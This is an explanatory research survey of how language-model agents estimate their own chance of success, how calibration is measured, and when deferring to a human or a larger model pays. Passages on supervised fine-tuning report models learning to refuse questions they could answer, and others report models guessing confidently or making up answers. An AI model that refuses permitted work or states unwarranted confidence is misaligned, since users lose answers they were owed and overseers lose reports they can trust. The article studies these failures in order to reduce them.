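# Why a language model's self-evaluation is hard to check and train, and how agents decide to seek help

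## What self-evaluation is and when asking for help pays

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, and uses each result to choose the next step. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an unfamiliar code base. It has read the error report and found a plausible cause. It can write and submit the patch, or it can first ask a stronger model or the engineer who maintains the code. If the plausible cause is the real one, asking the engineer wastes their time. If it isn't, submitting without asking gives the engineer a patch that doesn't work, and they may not find out for a while.

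*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also notes that overconfident agents risk serious failures and that agents that ask too often are inefficient. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) defines a helper as anything that takes a request and returns a response the model can use, such as a search tool, a stronger model or a human. Deferral means handing a step or a whole task to a stronger model or a person, and abstention means declining to answer or act.

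To decide well whether to ask for help, the agent seems to need self-evaluation, which is a judgement of whether it knows something, has answered correctly or will succeed at a task. Confidence is the probability of being right that such a judgement expresses.

### How a language model learns

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by assigning a probability to each token that could come next. The probability it assigns to a piece of text, when generating or scoring it, is that text's token probability. The model is not yet an assistant at this stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a model that may follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text.

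Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses to a set of instructions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the objective is to maximize the total log-probability of those responses. This objective has no term for whether the model could have produced a response unaided.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a task, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The objective is to maximize the average reward of the model's attempts. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by checking whether an arithmetic answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

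### Three meanings of "do you know?"

Self-evaluation can mean judging whether a specific, existing answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer and then judge the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True).

A model can also estimate whether it could answer a question before there is any answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues called the probability that it can P(IK), for "I know", and measured the correct value as the fraction of the model's own sampled answers that are right. They point out that P(IK) concerns the model, whereas P(True) concerns the world, because an answer is right or wrong whoever proposed it.

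A model's confidence before it answers can properly differ from its confidence afterward. Say a model gets an arithmetic problem right in seven attempts out of ten. Before it starts, the correct confidence is 0.7. Once it has produced an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would give it 1 or 0. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) base their training method in *CALIBER* on this difference. They ask the model for one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers, then score the first against its success rate over many attempts and the second against whether that attempt was correct.

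In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) call the probability that an agent will finish its task P(IS), for "I succeed". They contrast knowing the capital of France with fixing a bug through a series of edits, commands and test runs. The software tasks they used required changes to 107 lines across about four files on average. Success at such a task doesn't depend on any single fact. An agent may lack a fact and look it up, or have every fact it needs and still break something in one of the files. The estimate also depends on when it is made, because an agent that has read only the task description has less to go on than one that can also see a finished patch.

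### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be taken from its token probabilities, stated by the model in words or numbers, or inferred from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating these as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. The usual metrics can be used with any of these sources, because they need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each case.

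Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, it is right in 70% of the cases where it gives 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. A model can have either without the other. In an invented example, models A and B answer the same ten questions. Both get the same six right and the same four wrong, and they differ only in their confidence.

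| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Model A has one bin, with confidence 0.60 and six right out of ten, so its error is zero. Model B has a gap of 0.05 on six predictions and 0.85 on the other four, so its error is 0.37. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. If one wide bin ran from 0.8 to 1, it would hold all of B's predictions, with average confidence 0.91 and accuracy 0.60, and the error would be 0.31.

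AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Model B scores 1 even though its confidence on its wrong answers is far too high, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

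Finlay and colleagues point out that a model can look calibrated under ECE by always reporting its average accuracy, as model A does, even though this gives no information about which answers are wrong. Model B's fault is easier to fix. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that AUROC does not change under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, so someone who has seen how B's past answers turned out can relabel 0.95 as "almost certainly right" and 0.85 as "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones because A gives them all 0.60.

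The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both kinds of fault raise it. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. The algebra is short. If the true probability is p and the model reports r, the expected score is

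p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. If the true probability is 0.60, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.60 and 0.33 for reporting 0.90. Because the average penalty is lowest when the report equals the true probability, the score is useful for training as well as measurement.

### When asking pays

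Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Alone, the agent succeeds with probability p, so carrying on is worth p on average. With help it succeeds with probability h but pays a cost c, in the same units, so asking is worth h − c. Asking pays when

h − c > p.

Rearranged, this is h − p > c. The left side is the value of help, the amount by which help raises the chance of success before subtracting c.

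If a helper has h = 0.95 and c = 0.15, asking is worth 0.80, so the agent should ask whenever its own chance of success is below 0.80. An agent with a confidence of 0.90 but a true chance of 0.60 does not ask, and it averages 0.60 per task instead of 0.80, a loss of 0.20. An error of the same size in the other direction, a confidence of 0.30, would do no harm here, because an agent with a true chance of 0.60 should ask anyway. Underconfidence does harm on easy tasks, where an agent with a true chance of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.70 asks needlessly and loses 0.15.

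Applying the rule to the ten predictions, with the same helper and cost, shows what each metric misses. Model A's confidence is always below the 0.80 cut-off, so it asks every time and earns 0.80 per question. Model B's is always above 0.80, so it never asks and earns 0.60, despite its perfect AUROC. An agent that asked on exactly the four questions it would get wrong would earn 0.92. Model B could reach that figure with a cut-off of 0.90, but Model A could not reach it with any cut-off.

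This reasoning is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described an email assistant that estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting, then acted, asked or did nothing. He plotted the expected value of each option against that probability and switched options where the lines crossed. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more harm, so the crossing points move and the assistant should require a higher probability before acting. The same calculation applies when the uncertainty is about the program's competence rather than the user's wishes. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved the version closest to the rule here, for a classifier that can pass a case to a second one that uses more compute. The best policy is to pass the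 case on exactly when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty set for the extra compute.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this to a small language model that can hand over to a larger one, and adds a limit on how much a wrong confidence can cost. With success worth 1 and the break-even threshold in use, the average loss is never more than the average gap between confidence and true probability. A decision goes wrong only if the threshold lies between the two, and the loss is then the distance from the true probability to the threshold, which is shorter than the whole gap. (In the example above, the gap is 0.30 and the loss 0.20.)

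Shaikh concludes that better confidence estimates help more than a cleverer decision rule, and that the central problem is failures that look like successes. In his simulation, when 30% of the failing cases produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though more cases needed handing over. Since Shaikh generated the data from the theory's own assumptions, the result illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often real models fail that way. He also recommends minimising the Brier score rather than ECE, for the reason model A illustrates.

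The rule is simple because it covers only one decision, whether to ask now or never, and assumes that the costs and the helper's success rate are known. A real agent, however, can try another step and decide again with more information. For a human helper, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) breaks the cost into a fee for submitting a question, a fee for the answer, and a charge for every period spent waiting. In one worked case, the best policy is to ask at once when the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed attempts when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that if the helper's success rate is the same for every task, the rule needs only a threshold on the agent's own confidence.

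The rule also needs an honest estimate of p, and ordinary training gives little reason to expect one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Because p is specific to each model, it is also hard to check and to teach by example.

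Researchers have responded in four ways. Kadavath and colleagues take confidence from the probabilities the model already assigns to tokens, which they found well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. Gul and colleagues use RL to train a help-seeking policy, a learned rule that maps the agent's situation to whether it continues alone or asks for help, without an explicit probability. Their reward shrinks as the model searches more. Min and colleagues use a separate model to follow the agent's progress and determine when to call for help.

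## Why self-evaluation is hard to check and to teach by example

You can check a model's geography by looking up the capital of Australia, and the correct answer is the same for every model. But no reference work lists whether a particular model knows that capital. The rule for asking for help depends on the same kind of unlisted fact, because it uses p, the chance that this particular agent will succeed.

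### The missing ground truth

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. The large one answers "Canberra" every time, and the small one does so half the time. The right confidence is then about 1 for the large model and 0.5 for the small one. It can also differ between checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Knowing every capital in the world wouldn't let an annotator supply these numbers, because they depend on the model. Someone has to run the model and measure how often it answers correctly.

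Test sets with fixed labels don't remove the difficulty of checking self-evaluation. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object to SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions meant to measure whether models know their limits. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable whether the respondent is a one-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model or a human. A model could sort all such questions correctly through reading comprehension, without any information about itself.

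The usual substitute is a capability label, which marks whether a given model can solve a given question. Researchers make it by sampling several attempts from the model, grading them and applying a rule to the grades. The trouble is the rule. Take a model that gets a question right 40% of the time, and let it try five times. If one right attempt is enough, the chance that the question gets the label "can solve" is

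1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

If it takes at least three, the chance is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, apply the lenient rule to open-ended maths problems and the stricter one to multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is more likely. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, use an even stricter rule. They take ten attempts and count a question as known only if all ten are right. *TIAR* (2026), which describes a method for teaching abstention, uses an even more lenient rule and counts a question as unknown only if every attempt is wrong. The table gives the chance of a "can solve" label under each rule, assuming ten attempts for the rule in *TIAR*.

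| Rule for "can solve" | Model right 40% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten attempts right | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| At least one of five right | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| At least three of five right | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| All ten right | 0.0001 | 0.35 |

The right rule depends on how the agent will use the label. If it can try a bug fix five times and run the tests after each one, it needs only one success, so the lenient rule fits. If it gets only one try, the relevant number is its 0.4 chance of success. With the earlier helper, asking was worthwhile whenever p was below 0.80, so the agent should ask, but under the lenient rule it would nearly always proceed alone. Yang and colleagues state that their labels describe ability under their sampling procedure, not accuracy on a single attempt. Cheng and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting for how cautious the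 assistant should be, and the more questions they labelled "I don't know", the more often it declined to answer. A capability label therefore depends on a judgment about how bad mistakes are, and more sampling can't remove that dependence.

A researcher can skip the rule and use the fraction of correct attempts, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). That fraction is imprecise when there are few attempts, but a researcher can solve this by paying for more. Five attempts at a question with a true success rate of 0.4 give a fraction with a standard error of about 0.22, and reducing that to 0.05 takes about a hundred attempts. Grading also introduces errors. Cheng and colleagues check whether the reference answer appears in the model's response, which agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. Seo and colleagues point to datasets that list only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field,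 so a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong.

Sampling can also miss information that is in the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates and had a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, score them all. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Whether the model "knows" those answers depends partly on how knowledge is defined, and Gekhman and colleagues note that the field has no settled definition.

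The sampled success rate seems the better guide for an agent deciding whether to ask for help, because an answer the model never produces doesn't finish the task. But whether the model lacks the answer or fails to recall it does affect what kind of help would be enough. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for recall failures by supplying only the first token of the answer. A model that can complete the answer from there needs a hint more than it needs an expert.

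### One task gives one outcome

If an agent reports a confidence of 0.7 and then fails, the failure doesn't show that 0.7 was wrong, since an agent with a true 0.7 chance of success fails three times in ten. Researchers therefore measure calibration over groups of cases, and the groups have to be fairly large. Estimating a success rate near 70% to within five percentage points, with the usual 95% certainty, takes roughly 320 graded tasks, all with the same reported confidence.

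Checking a model's confidence against repeated attempts is practical for short questions, because the same question can be asked many times. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, defines calibration on a single question as agreement between the stated confidence and the share of repeated samples that are right. Long agent tasks are much harder to repeat, since each run may take hours and yields one success or one failure. In a sandbox, the task can still be repeated given enough time and compute. Outside one, repeating it may be impossible, because the engineer has already read the patch and the code base has changed, so the second attempt is at a different task.

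An agent that passes a group test can also be wrong about individual tasks. It might report a 0.7 chance of success on each of a hundred tasks and succeed at 70 of them, which is perfect calibration, when its true chance was 0.9 on half and 0.5 on the other half. If it asks for help whenever its estimate is below 0.80, it will ask on all hundred tasks, although it should ask only on the harder fifty.

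All this makes checking harder than training. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities even when each task yields a single outcome, so a training method needs the outcomes of many tasks but doesn't need anyone to know p for any one of them.

Some tasks have no grader to label answers as correct or incorrect. Pres and colleagues observe that many kinds of consistency need no outside truth, since a program or another model can compare two responses directly. Calibration is an exception, because a model can't compute whether its own answers are correct. It can check that it gives the same answer ten times out of ten, but all ten may be wrong. If an agent drafts a market analysis or recommends a redesign, nobody may be able to mark the result right or wrong, and more sampling won't produce a label. This is awkward because an agent needs self-evaluation more on these tasks than on tasks with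 a test suite, where it can often just run the tests.

The remaining option is to train self-evaluation on tasks that have graders and hope that it carries over to tasks that don't. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned models to predict whether given answers were right, and the predictions held up on social-science questions even though the training data had almost none. Transfer from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones was harder than the reverse. But testing transfer also requires graded answers, so these tests can't show whether self-evaluation carries over to tasks that have no grader.

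### Why imitation is a poor teacher

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a target response for every example, and for "do you know this?" the target has to come from the model being trained. In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason self-evaluation skills are hard to teach through SFT.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size from different developers. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Labels recording which questions one model got right would therefore be wrong for another about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Training on those wrong labels would teach a model to decline some questions it can answer and to answer others confidently when it can only guess. The labels should be wrong even more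 often for models further apart in ability.

This difficulty can be overcome by labeling questions separately for each model, based on its own attempts to answer them, though this takes extra work. Cheng and colleagues did so for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta. After training on its own labels, the model correctly answered or properly declined up to 79% of test questions. But SFT also made it decline questions it had been able to answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on the quiz dataset TriviaQA fell from 45.05% to 28.57% after SFT on labels of this kind. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models also still make up answers after the training.

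Self-evaluation is hard to teach by example partly because fitting correct labels doesn't require a model to learn about itself. A model that is good at science and weak at history can fit most of the labels by declining history questions. To measure how well such shortcuts work, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get right. Its inputs were vectors from sBERT, a model of 22.7 million parameters that turns sentences into vectors. The classifier had no access to Llama's internal activity, but its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

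The researchers then split ParaRel, the dataset with the highest figure, so that training and test questions came from different domains. The AUROC of the sBERT classifier fell from 0.83 to 0.58. A classifier that used Llama's own hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it reads, fell from 0.89 to 0.70. A good deal of the apparent self-knowledge was therefore knowledge of which subjects are hard, but not all of it.

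Kapoor and colleagues found a similar mixed result with a different method. They kept the labels for whether the model had answered correctly but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so that only the questions could predict the labels. A model trained on these data did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the original answers.

An agent that asks for help on every history question may do well for a while. This shortcut fails when the subject changes, or when the agent knows the answer to only one of two similar questions. Zhu and colleagues show that the second situation is common in the training data. Many questions whose target is "I don't know" have internal representations very close to those of questions whose target is an answer. They call this a static conflict and blame it for part of the excess refusals. If a model knows the birthplace of one minor painter but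 not another's, SFT trains it to give opposite responses to inputs it barely distinguishes, and it can easily learn to refuse both.

### A label that goes out of date

Training also changes what the model can do, while the labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict. To observe it, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions that it already answered correctly and with the most certainty, which should have taught it little new. Even so, the probability it gave to the right option rose on 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. A rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model now had the answer, but some "I don't know" labels would have become false during training, and the model would have kept learning from them. Their method drops a question from the "I don't know" set if this probability rises in such a trial run.

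Training can also reduce a model's ability. Yang and colleagues trained six models to output a bare label, "self-solve" or "delegate", and on average the models kept only 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. They could then no longer solve many of the questions labelled "self-solve". The researchers therefore sampled new attempts from each trained model and judged its decisions against them. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead sorts its test questions by what the model could answer before training, so a question the model has since learned to answer still counts as one it should decline.

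These problems can be avoided. One option is to relabel as training proceeds, though Kapoor and colleagues expect this to be a challenging learning problem in its own right. In their own experiments, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a small set of added weights for self-evaluation. This keeps the labels accurate but requires switching between two sets of weights. The shifting target is a practical engineering problem, and it arises only when the same weights are used for both answering and self-evaluation.

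An example of help-seeking over a long task has to show when to ask as well as whether to ask. An agent that may ask only once should probably save its request for the worst moment, while one that may ask five times needn't, so a demonstration written for one limit misleads an agent with another. Min and colleagues add that there are too many possible trajectories to annotate and that even people struggle to pick the best moment. Twenty steps with a choice at each give about a million patterns of asking, even before counting what could happen after each request. Enough runs with and without help would in theory show which pattern is best, but nobody will do that many in practice.

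### Does a model predict its own success better than another model can?

More hopefully, a model may already have inside information about what it knows, so that training need only bring it out. Researchers call this privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the criterion that a model with such access should judge its own state better than another model with the same outside information. In a common test, researchers train two models on the same record of one of the models' results, then compare how well each predicts that model.

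Kapoor and colleagues found that a model had no advantage in judging its own answers. Mistral 7B predicted whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. But both models could see the answer, so this was a test of P(True), and a better-informed model should do better on that test.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict whether Llama answers questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When Llama's answers were visible, Qwen predicted better, as one would expect from the stronger model. When the answers were hidden, the two did about equally well, with 78.2% accuracy for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama. Those two figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and always predicting success would score about the same. Xiao and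 colleagues also saw similar results in other model families and without any training, which is more persuasive.

Ashuach and colleagues then showed how such comparisons could hide a real advantage. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. On full test sets, classifiers that used another model's hidden states mostly did as well as those that used the model's own. Models tend to get the same factual questions right, so hidden states that reflect whether Gemma can recall a fact also help predict whether Llama can. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, using the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions in every pairing they tried, but no advantage for maths.

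This is the best evidence that a model's internal state contains information about its factual knowledge that an outsider lacks. But the test is generous because it keeps only the questions on which the other model's success or failure wrongly predicts this model's. An agent has to decide about all its questions, and over the full sets most of the advantage disappears. The difference between facts and maths makes sense if the private signal comes from retrieving a memory. Ashuach and colleagues found that the factual advantage grew through the network's layers, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the signal may be of limited use to an agent fixing bugs, whose success depends more on a long chain of steps than on any one fact.

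*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its text through the same layers several times. Across questions, the model's hidden states predicted success no better than a fine-tuned language model that read only the visible text. Between two attempts at the same question, the hidden states still held some signal about success, which the question's difficulty can't explain. Such a signal could help an agent partway through a task judge whether its current attempt is going wrong.

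Results on predicting a model's behaviour, as opposed to its correctness, are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own responses. Neither model predicted its own responses better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its choices help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. Neither result settles much about asking for help, because a model could predict its answer perfectly and still not detect that the answer is wrong.

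If an agent has at most a small advantage in judging itself, a separate model can judge it instead. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on graded answers from eight models, each answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single target model. It carried over to new models better than to new datasets, where it needed some graded examples to restore its calibration. Its skill came from the phrasing of the answers, its own knowledge of the world, and learning which kinds of question a model tends to get right. Training it still required running all eight models and grading their answers.

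## The case for calibrated token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so some measure of its confidence is available without asking for one. On this view, an agent's designers should read those probabilities, correct them using tasks with known outcomes, and have the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. Nobody has to write example answers to "do you know this?" for training. The correction also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the outcomes it relies on don't go out of date as they do during SFT. A few hundred outcomes may be enough.

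Pretraining also gives a reason to expect token probabilities to be calibrated. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that puts 70% on its preferred answer to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the 70% would reduce its penalty. If each question has two possible answers, lowering it to 60% cuts the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. The argument then assumes, plausibly, that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments.

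### From token probabilities to a confidence

Suppose a model's answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The answer likelihood is their product, 0.36. Longer answers have more factors and so tend to score lower, even if the model is just as sure of each token. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.71 here, removes this effect. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 1.41, and a higher perplexity means less confidence.

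Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose. If a token has probability 0.5 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is 0.69. If the rest is spread evenly over fifty alternatives, the entropy is 2.65. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it uses only the chosen token's probability. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens of an answer gives a single score for the answer.

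P(True) reduces the judgement to one token. Kadavath and colleagues asked the model whether its proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False" and used the probability it assigned to "(A)". The length of the answer then matters much less, because the model is judging a statement it has already been given.

### The early evidence

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This is worrying for agents, which often face situations where none of the actions they have considered is right.

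P(True) was harder to calibrate. With no worked examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%, but with twenty it was reasonably well calibrated. It also improved when the model could see five of its own attempts before judging one of them, although this helped less with code and worked maths solutions than with short answers.

P(IK), the probability that the model can answer at all, needed training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicted the label. P(IK) does not fit the pure form of this view, because it is a new predictor built on the model and needs capability data of the kind described earlier.

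It was very well calibrated on trivia, which they trained it on. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter version did on other tasks. "Wider training" means training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions, so neither training set included the grade-school maths problems.

| Test questions | Trivia training only: AUROC | Brier score | Wider training: AUROC | Brier score |
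|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

In the arithmetic row, which is the most informative, a predictor trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after wider training. Its probabilities reflected which sums were harder but were too inaccurate for a threshold set on trivia to work. On most new tasks the predictor was underconfident, which would make an agent ask for help too often. But on grade-school maths, wider training turned the underconfidence into overconfidence, so there is no consistent bias to correct for.

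P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, although the training questions had no documents with them. An agent could use this to check whether a search had found anything useful.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a complete help-seeking system, KnowNo, on uncorrected token probabilities. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

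1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four different next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gets the list back as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo reads the probability of each letter. Every option is now one token, so length and wording matter far less.
3. KnowNo drops every option whose probability is below a cut-off.
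4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks a person to choose between them.

Suppose the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.62, the metal bowl 0.25, two other actions 0.08 and 0.05, and the fifth option almost 0. With a cut-off of 0.20, only the two bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl had got 0.85 and the metal bowl 0.10, the robot would have used the plastic bowl without asking.

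The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of options that contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right option in each, which took between an hour and a half and four hours. For a target of 85%, KnowNo sets the cut-off so that the model's probability for the right option reaches it in 341 of the 400 scenarios. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401. The chance that it reaches the cut-off is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so Ren and colleagues lower the cut-off until the guarantee holds for 99% of them.

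This is attractive because the guarantee doesn't depend on good probabilities. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards options D and E, the plans still met the 85% target. The robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%, so poorer self-evaluation would have taken more of the person's time without making the plans less reliable.

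The guarantee assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, that the person answers correctly, that the text describes the scene fully, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues apply the method to whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability given to any of its correct steps.

In a food-sorting task with a 75% success target, a real robot arm that could ask for help succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which adds options until their probabilities sum to a set level, asked for help at 72% of steps to reach the same rate of correct plans. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time but the robot finished only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover physical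 failures such as dropped objects.

Those are a lot of questions, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. If someone asks for "a few blocks", the robot can't work out how many they want, however much it knows. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate this kind of uncertainty, which lies in the request, from uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. Token probabilities mix the two. An agent needs to separate them, because the user can say which bowl they meant but may not know how to fix the bug.

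The guarantee also holds only on average, so a robot could meet an 85% target overall while failing on most instructions of one rare type. KnowNo fixes a success rate and tries to keep the list of options short, but unlike the earlier rule, to ask when h − p > c, it doesn't weigh each request against the burden of asking.

### Deferring single steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to longer tasks and uses a larger model in place of the person. Its agent works through ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in up to 50 steps. At each step, a small model reasons and then picks an action. If the action's perplexity is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and picks the action instead.

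They set the threshold on 100 practice runs so that the agent would call the large model five times per run on average. The threshold therefore reflects a budget and not a calibrated probability, since setting it used no information about which actions were right. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the agent made about 3.6 calls per run instead of five, partly because each good action by the large model changed the situations the small model faced next.

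In July 2026, a different team published a successor, *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026). It adds a small classifier that monitors the small model's hidden states and stops the model's reasoning once the intended action no longer changes. The perplexity is read only after that. Farzaneh and Simeone use complete runs to choose the stopping and deferral thresholds together, so that with 90% probability the success rate stays above a chosen floor and the share of deferred steps stays below a chosen ceiling. This guarantee, too, assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

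The table compares the two methods with their baselines. For ALFWorld, the cost is the total bill for 400 runs. For the other two tasks, the table instead gives the average number of reasoning tokens the small model writes per problem, which leaves out the cost of using the large model.

| Task | Method | Success | Share deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Small model alone | 0.683 | 0 | $9.22 |
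| | Deferral at random | 0.770 | about 15% | $14.15 |
| | Deferral by perplexity | 0.808 | about 15% | $16.25 |
| | Large model alone | 0.783 | all | $45.21 |
| Grade-school maths | Small model alone | 0.852 | 0 | 173 tokens |
| | Full reasoning, then deferral | 0.864 | 8% | 173 tokens |
| | Short reasoning, then deferral | 0.890 | 26% | 18 tokens |
| | Large model alone | 0.906 | all | not given |
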